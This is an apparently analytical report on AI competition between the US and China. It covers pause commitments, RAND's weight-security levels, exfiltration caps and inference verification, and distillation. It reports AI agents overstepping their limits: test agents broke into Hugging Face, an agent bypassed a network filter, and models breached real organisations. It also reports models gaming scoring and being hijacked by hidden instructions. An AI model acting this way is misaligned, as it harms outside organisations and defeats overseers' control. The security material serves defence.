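Showing that rivalry has reduced safety work would require comparing what developers do with what they would have done without a rival. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to come from changes over time in developers' safety spending, safety staffing, testing time, model delays and the binding rules they work under. Companies publish little about spending, staffing or testing time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights or check what they report about themselves. Delays and rules are easier to see from outside, so most of the evidence concerns those.

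A company that cuts safety work may be worried about American rivals rather than Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, while their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An American company that stopped for three months would probably lose its place to another American company well before a Chinese one caught up. The two pressures are hard to tell apart when a government refuses to regulate for fear of China, because each company then cannot be sure that its domestic rivals will take the same precautions.

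### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic had a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that day, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. The two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

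| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
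| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation where the formal models predict the least safety. Anthropic also does not have to delay unless it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

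Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is very close to the reasoning of the race models, and it comes from a company explaining its own conduct. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise because of a race it expected. Its introduction and its appendix on competitors refer only to other developers and never mention China. The "significant lead" condition would also usually fail because of OpenAI or Google before any Chinese company became relevant.

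Competition was not the only reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. It is also unclear how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic in the comments argues that a pause always really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

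The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

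### What Washington did in the name of competition

The Trump administration has used China as an argument against slowing down. In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sacks has argued along the same lines, claiming that "every month counts". But Trump also has reasons for disliking AI rules that don't depend on China. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs.

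On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord for advocating steps like his own proposal for embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access. The accord is weak evidence that rivalry has harmed safety, because nobody can show that Washington would have passed a law instead if China had been further behind. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws.

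Anyone who opposes safety rules because of China also needs to estimate how much the rules would slow American AI development. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that the United States has a tenfold advantage in compute, which gives it a lead of one to two years. It concludes that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and that the effect may not even be negative. The estimated lead seems high compared with Epoch AI's estimate of seven months, but a rule that delayed development by a few weeks would take up only a small part of either. The argument holds for testing and reporting requirements, but not for a year-long pause.

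National security concerns have sometimes led Washington to demand more caution. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the company to suspend the model over concerns about its hacking ability. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A government that worries about what foreigners could do with a model has a reason to test it before release, so rivalry between states can increase safety work as well as reduce it.

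The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Competition between states is a more natural explanation for this change than for the weaker pause pledges, though defence contracts also pay well. However, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result.

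### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

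OpenAI responded with delays. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked that pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

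Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August, it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts at six weeks or more. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow and is withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also bars a newly trained frontier model from working on its successors for 14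 days, except for safety research.

Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and a larger share of a lead over another American company. A developer that thought the smallest lead decided everything would never give up six weeks, so these delays are evidence against the bleakest models of competition. But the delays were short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195*, less than two months after it shelved the previous version. Google's Demis Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's call in September, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Supporting a slower pace is compatible with releasing models, but it evidently did not oblige Google to release fewer.

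The pauses are better evidence than statements of willingness because they required companies to give something up. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", stating that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter is evidence of concern about speed well within the companies, but not of an actual delay. The companies' leaders set stricter conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said in the first half of 2026 that they would support a slowdown or pause, but none offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute observes that each call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

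### How Chinese and American developers compare

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
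|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

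A company's own choices seem to affect its score more than its country does. The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is nearly twice as large. Mistral came last, even though it is outside the US-China rivalry and works under European Union rules.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey, and none of them has published a full safety framework. Chinese companies do better under "current harms", which measures how models and safeguards perform. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta and xAI in that category. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the kind of prohibition on superintelligence that the institute campaigns for. Removing it would probably change the grades little, but the grade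 for existential safety also partly reflects a judgement about which strategies are credible.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests models directly, so its results don't depend on what developers disclose. Its tracker, launched in December, measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's best models, but 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. Nvidia's open model was also the easiest to hijack with hidden instructions, at 94.3 percent. The main divide in these results is between open and closed models, which only partly matches the divide between China and the United States.

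China has more binding national rules than the United States, even though it is behind in AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could sway opinion. New rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents because of them. Beijing is therefore willing to make its companies withdraw products during the race. But these rules deal with public opinion and emotional dependence, so they are little evidence of whether anyone is testing for catastrophic risks. The institute's panel gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment and attributed the marks they did earn largely to Chinese regulation, not to their own safety leadership.

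### Would a lead over China buy time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development has to slow down so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly controlled group of agents might do with greater abilities. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that today's models are a rich source of evidence, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

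Amodei proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that they then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic has already begun the first step alone. He insists that the United States must keep its lead in the meantime. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports for this: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In the November essay, he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

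American developers can delay their progress by no more than the length of their lead before China catches up. Suppose American models are seven months ahead and Chinese labs keep up their pace. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in seven months. If they work at half speed, China takes 14 months, but American models will have made seven months' worth of progress by then, so the total delay is still seven months. The year or two that Amodei wants would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

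Some Chinese progress comes from copying American models, so a slower American frontier would probably slow Chinese labs as well. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls would be about long enough to be useful, but only if every leading American company slowed down together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between these companies are legally difficult and would need the government's help, but the government has so far refused to slow AI development.

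Chinese critics see the plan as a way to keep their country behind. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, though only second-hand, and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The critics are self-interested, but they identify a real conflict within the proposal. The measures that protect the American lead require China to accept a permanent disadvantage, while the last step requires its government's cooperation.

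American critics doubt whether Anthropic would use the time well, or should be the one to decide. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but describes it as a contest for market share and investors' money that Anthropic is currently winning. On this view, China does not explain the pace well and is an excuse for letting companies regulate themselves. The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead on safety by also leading on capability, which encourages everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

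Others criticize the proposed remedy. In November, Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider that far too weak and want to ban AI that humans can't control. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves and that nobody would restrain the officials who enforced them.

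### China, or the company next door?

Timing is the best available clue to whether rivalry reduced safety work. The gap between American and Chinese models changed little during 2026, and American companies competed as hard in November as they had in February. Yet Anthropic loosened its promise to pause at the start of the year, then delayed its own work in late summer and again in November. A steady rivalry can't by itself explain both the loosening and the delays. The summer's incidents are a better explanation for the delays, since most of the delays followed directly from a specific failure, and Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for slowing down. Rivalry may still have kept the delays short, but they may also have been short because repairs such as fixing a network filter don't take long.

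Competition weakened at least one formal safety commitment, according to Anthropic. The evidence that competition with China in particular had this effect is much weaker, and most of the argument depends on China's influence on US policy. If fear of China keeps Congress from imposing the same rules on every American company, each company has to worry about the others, and a promise to pause alone becomes harder to keep. This is plausible, but American politicians have resisted regulating the technology industry for many other reasons.

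Direct proof would be a record of a company deciding to shorten a test or move staff off safety work because a Chinese model was about to appear. Companies don't publish such records. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic and that OpenAI has agreed to admit them in some form. If their access resembles an employee's, they may be the first outsiders able to see such a decision.

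## How could a model's weights be stolen, and can a state be kept out?

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a country that trails in AI could close the whole gap with one successful theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out what developers would have to do to prevent this. It found that developers could do a lot to stop criminals and dishonest employees, but nobody could yet meet the standard needed to stop the most capable states.

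### One file on many machines

A company has to load a model's weights onto every group of chips that answers customers, so it can't lock them in a safe as it could a chemical formula. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The thief also needs the architecture, or how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal it. The developer can't monitor, restrict or recall a stolen copy.

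A model's weights are easier to protect than its architecture. The weights file is very large, so moving it takes time and leaves traces. Hardly anyone needs access to the whole file, because staff can work with the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. An engineer can remember an architecture, however, and much training data comes from public websites.

The concern is mostly American, since Chinese labs that publish their weights leave much less to steal.

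### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes a thief could use to get closer to the weights. It included a route only if someone had used it against a real system or several experts vouched for it. The routes fall into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
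| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in the software that a developer uses |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Misuse of passwords and accounts |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Badly configured systems and less secure copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and copying through outputs |
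| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, including on signals that hardware gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from an intruder to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers of equipment, code and services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and planted employees |

Only 15 of the 38 routes, those in the first four rows, are hacking in the everyday sense. A developer with perfect software could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer or a dishonest supplier. RAND stresses that strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

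RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for states. To show the scale of state hacking, RAND cites an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

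The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. Many of those who work in national security told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a count of publicly known attacks understates what states can do. But outsiders can't check that claim, and people who work in national security may be inclined to overstate the threat.

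### What each security level requires

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside reviews |
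| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, tighter access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, a handful of trusted suppliers, eight layers |

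At SL3, a developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or someone posing as one. It therefore cuts the number of people who can reach the weights directly and gives everyone else an interface too limited to copy them through.

At SL4, the developer also has to enforce the most important limits with specialised hardware, because a state may know of flaws in software and general-purpose hardware that nobody else has found. In confidential computing, for example, the chip keeps the weights in a protected area even while using them, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them.

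SL5 adds rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Even so, RAND describes SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most such operations, and says that achieving it "is currently not possible".

RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and a developer that followed them fully might still lose its weights.

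### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the file gives the defender a simple precaution, a cap on how much data can leave the data centre. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). If the cap is 1 megabyte (MB), or 10⁶ bytes, per second, then

time to leave = 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At two bytes per weight, the time doubles to about 23 days. These figures assume the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves none for customers, which somebody would notice. The cap also has to cover the whole data centre. If a hundred servers each had their own allowance of 1 MB per second, a thief could copy out the one-byte-per-weight file in under three hours.

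A cap gives the security team time to notice a theft, but it doesn't stop one. If the team has a 10 percent chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs one day will succeed 90 percent of the time, and one who needs 11.6 days about 30 percent of the time.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing models reduces this margin, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

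The cap must still let the company do business. A megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of plain English, so 1 MB per second allows about 15 billion words a day. That is enough for many text services, but not for one that sends images, audio and video to millions of people. This may partly explain what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A cap also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

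### Checking what the model sends

A developer that can't lower the cap any further can check whether the outgoing data matches what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to catch an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies.

The method relies on how a model generates text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using a random-looking number generated from a starting value called the seed. If the developer records the seed, a second, isolated server can repeat the calculation and should pick the same tokens. Chips round their sums slightly differently, so a few tokens will differ even when nothing is wrong. To avoid detection, an intruder who alters a reply to hide data in it has to keep the changes within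 those small differences.

In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues found that this left less than 0.5 percent of the largest model's traffic usable for smuggling, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. That is nearly as long as China's average lag of seven months, so a Chinese lab might have built an equally good model by the time the theft was complete. An attacker who wanted the model for another purpose, such as hacking, would care less about the delay.

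The claim depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker has not compromised the second server or its software.
- Nobody can alter the log of requests, replies and seeds without leaving a trace.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the developer will check.
- Every reply that leaves the data centre belongs to a recorded request.
- Nobody leaks data through side channels, such as the timing of messages, or physically steals the machines.

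A criminal might find all of these hard to overcome, but a state that can plant staff or tamper with hardware could attack the second server or the log directly. The tests also covered models far smaller than the trillion-weight example. The false-alarm rate is unclear too. It is below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the main text, a gap that could mean up to a hundred times as many false alarms to investigate. One of the five authors works at Anthropic, so at least one developer has taken an interest in the idea. The scheme looks like a useful extra layer of the kind SL4 calls for, but it covers only one of the routes by which weights could be stolen.

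### What thieves have taken so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

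The best-documented theft of AI secrets was committed by an employee and did not include model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

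In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts. Prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Hals reported for Reuters in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, and Ding is appealing.

The material described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. It could help someone build a system for training models, but it contained no finished model. Google found out only in late 2023, when it learned that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in China, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). His lawyer argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of employees could see them. The jury rejected that argument,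 but if the number is right, thousands of people could have taken the same material.

Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the judge's ruling that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, did not notice it for well over a year. SL3 should stop an employee like Ding, and it is two levels below the one meant to stop the most capable states. Google may have tightened its rules since then, and it may always have guarded weights more closely than design documents.

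### How secure are developers today?

Outsiders can't tell which of RAND's security levels any developer has reached, even from the Future of Life Institute's grades. RAND noted in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures for the lower levels, which is encouraging but provides little information about any one company.

There isn't yet an accepted way to check, either. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field most needs. Methods for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level test attacks came second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work at Irregular, a company that sells audits and test attacks, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from both recommendations. For this reason,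 RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check the paper.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told a House hearing that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) decided to steal them. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published the exchange. His view is consistent with RAND's finding about SL5, but it is one witness's opinion, not a test result.

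The breaches during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that two leading developers made fairly basic mistakes with very capable systems. Anthropic's tests were badly configured, and RAND expects a developer to train its staff about configuration errors and monitor for them as early as SL2. The breaches are only indirect evidence about the security of model weights. Companies don't keep their weights in test environments, so the breaches don't show that the weights were exposed.

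An AI agent that writes code inside a lab could be a kind of insider that RAND's five classes of attacker don't include. It may have broad access and work faster than people can monitor. Gekker and colleagues rank studying AI systems that attack their own infrastructure among the most cost-effective priorities.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival can also gain by stealing the methods behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They list 44 attack vectors and define five further security levels. These add to the levels for weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

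Between 2012 and 2023, according to their report, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A year of such improvements is therefore equivalent to nearly three times as much compute. Using the formula of about 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, a thief who stole a year's worth of methods would gain about five months. This is a little less than the gain from stealing the weights of the best American model, but it can last longer because better methods improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a stolen model goes out of date. The estimate is an upper limit, since labs often publish their methods or work out each other's, so the thief may gain only a head start.

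A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect an insight, which may fit into a sentence. An insight also exists in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated obtaining insights through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An employee can accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk or a conversation over dinner.

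The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. The first two levels involve little more than ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, separate networks and a programme to detect insider threats. At the fourth and fifth levels, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-standard background checks and accept limits on where they travel and whom they talk to.

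Such rules would probably slow research more than the equivalent rules for weights, because protecting ideas requires restricting the conversations through which researchers improve them. Weights are stored in a file, which a company can put behind a narrow interface while researchers keep working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might sensibly choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights.

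### The price of keeping a state out

RAND expects SL5 to require strict limits on the use of weights, a different design for data centres, and some preparations that take years. Under RAND's benchmark, a company would leave a serious fault in its service unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the cause.

Much weaker security measures have already slowed developers' research. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" (quoted in Conger, *Autonomous Threat*).

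Suppose tight security slows research by 10 percent, so that a developer loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. Theft of its best weights would wipe out the whole seven-month lead over China. The security is then worth the delay if it lowers the chance of theft that year by more than 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7). The 10 percent is only an illustration, and this rough calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model.

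The result is less favourable for the company. Its American competitors are usually only a few months behind, so 1.2 months is a large part of its commercial lead, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore buy too little security, so Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially.

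For now, a developer could come closer to SL5 with an unreleased model than with one that millions of people use. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND says more research is needed before a developer can serve customers at that level. In 2024 it recommended tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose, but two years later Gekker and colleagues still list a similar module as something to design and build.

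RAND thinks a company will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say much the same about the top two levels for insights. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no single company can handle the threat from states. RAND's Sella Nevo is an author of all three works, so these opinions aren't independent. The experts who thought SL3 would be enough against anyone presumably disagree. RAND also left out measures that would need novel research.

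The case for state help is still convincing because companies can't buy everything they need. A rich developer can hire guards and build isolated rooms, but only a government can share classified warnings about a planned attack or check staff against intelligence files. However, a developer that lets its own government help run its security has fewer ways to keep that government out. RAND's analysis mostly covers foreign states working in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home.

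The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI above every technical defence. Deterrence requires knowing who was responsible, and Ding's trial showed how hard it is to prove a government's involvement in court. Sanctions don't require that kind of proof. Two months after the judge rejected the espionage counts, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

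## How are a model's abilities copied without taking its weights?

A competitor can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. There is fairly good evidence that several of them did so, but much weaker evidence that distillation explains China's progress.

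### How distillation works

The copier goes through four steps:

1. It writes or collects questions in an area where it wants to improve, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the rest.

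In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced at position t. A student that gives each of the teacher's tokens a 10 percent chance has a loss of 2.3, which falls to 0.1 at 90 percent.

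In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned to match the teacher model's probabilities for all possible tokens, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so copiers now train on the text it produces.

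### What the student learns, and what it can't

The gain depends heavily on whether the copier can see the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on material from three commercial models, then tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH). Scores are percentages.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
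| Nothing extra | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The reasoning made an enormous difference on the easier test, but on the harder one it added at most five points to the student model's score from training on answers alone. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but it still learned something.

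Even the big jump may overstate the effect of distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's own instruction-following version of the same small model scored 77 percent on GSM8K before the team did any distillation. The two teams may have tested differently, but the raw model probably had much of the ability already and learned from its teacher models how to use it. Distillation can also fail. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models on about 1,000 answers each, and five showed no improvement on at least one of two mathematics tests.

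A developer copying another model's abilities still needs plenty of compute, because it must first pretrain a model good enough to learn from the other model's answers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills, while the large pretraining runs behind flagship models depend on access to computing power. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. The copied model can set tasks and grade attempts, but the new model has to generate the attempts itself because it learns from them.

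Distillation saves the cost of producing good training data. A lab that has money but can't buy enough chips can use another company's chips by paying for its model's answers.

### When it breaks the rules

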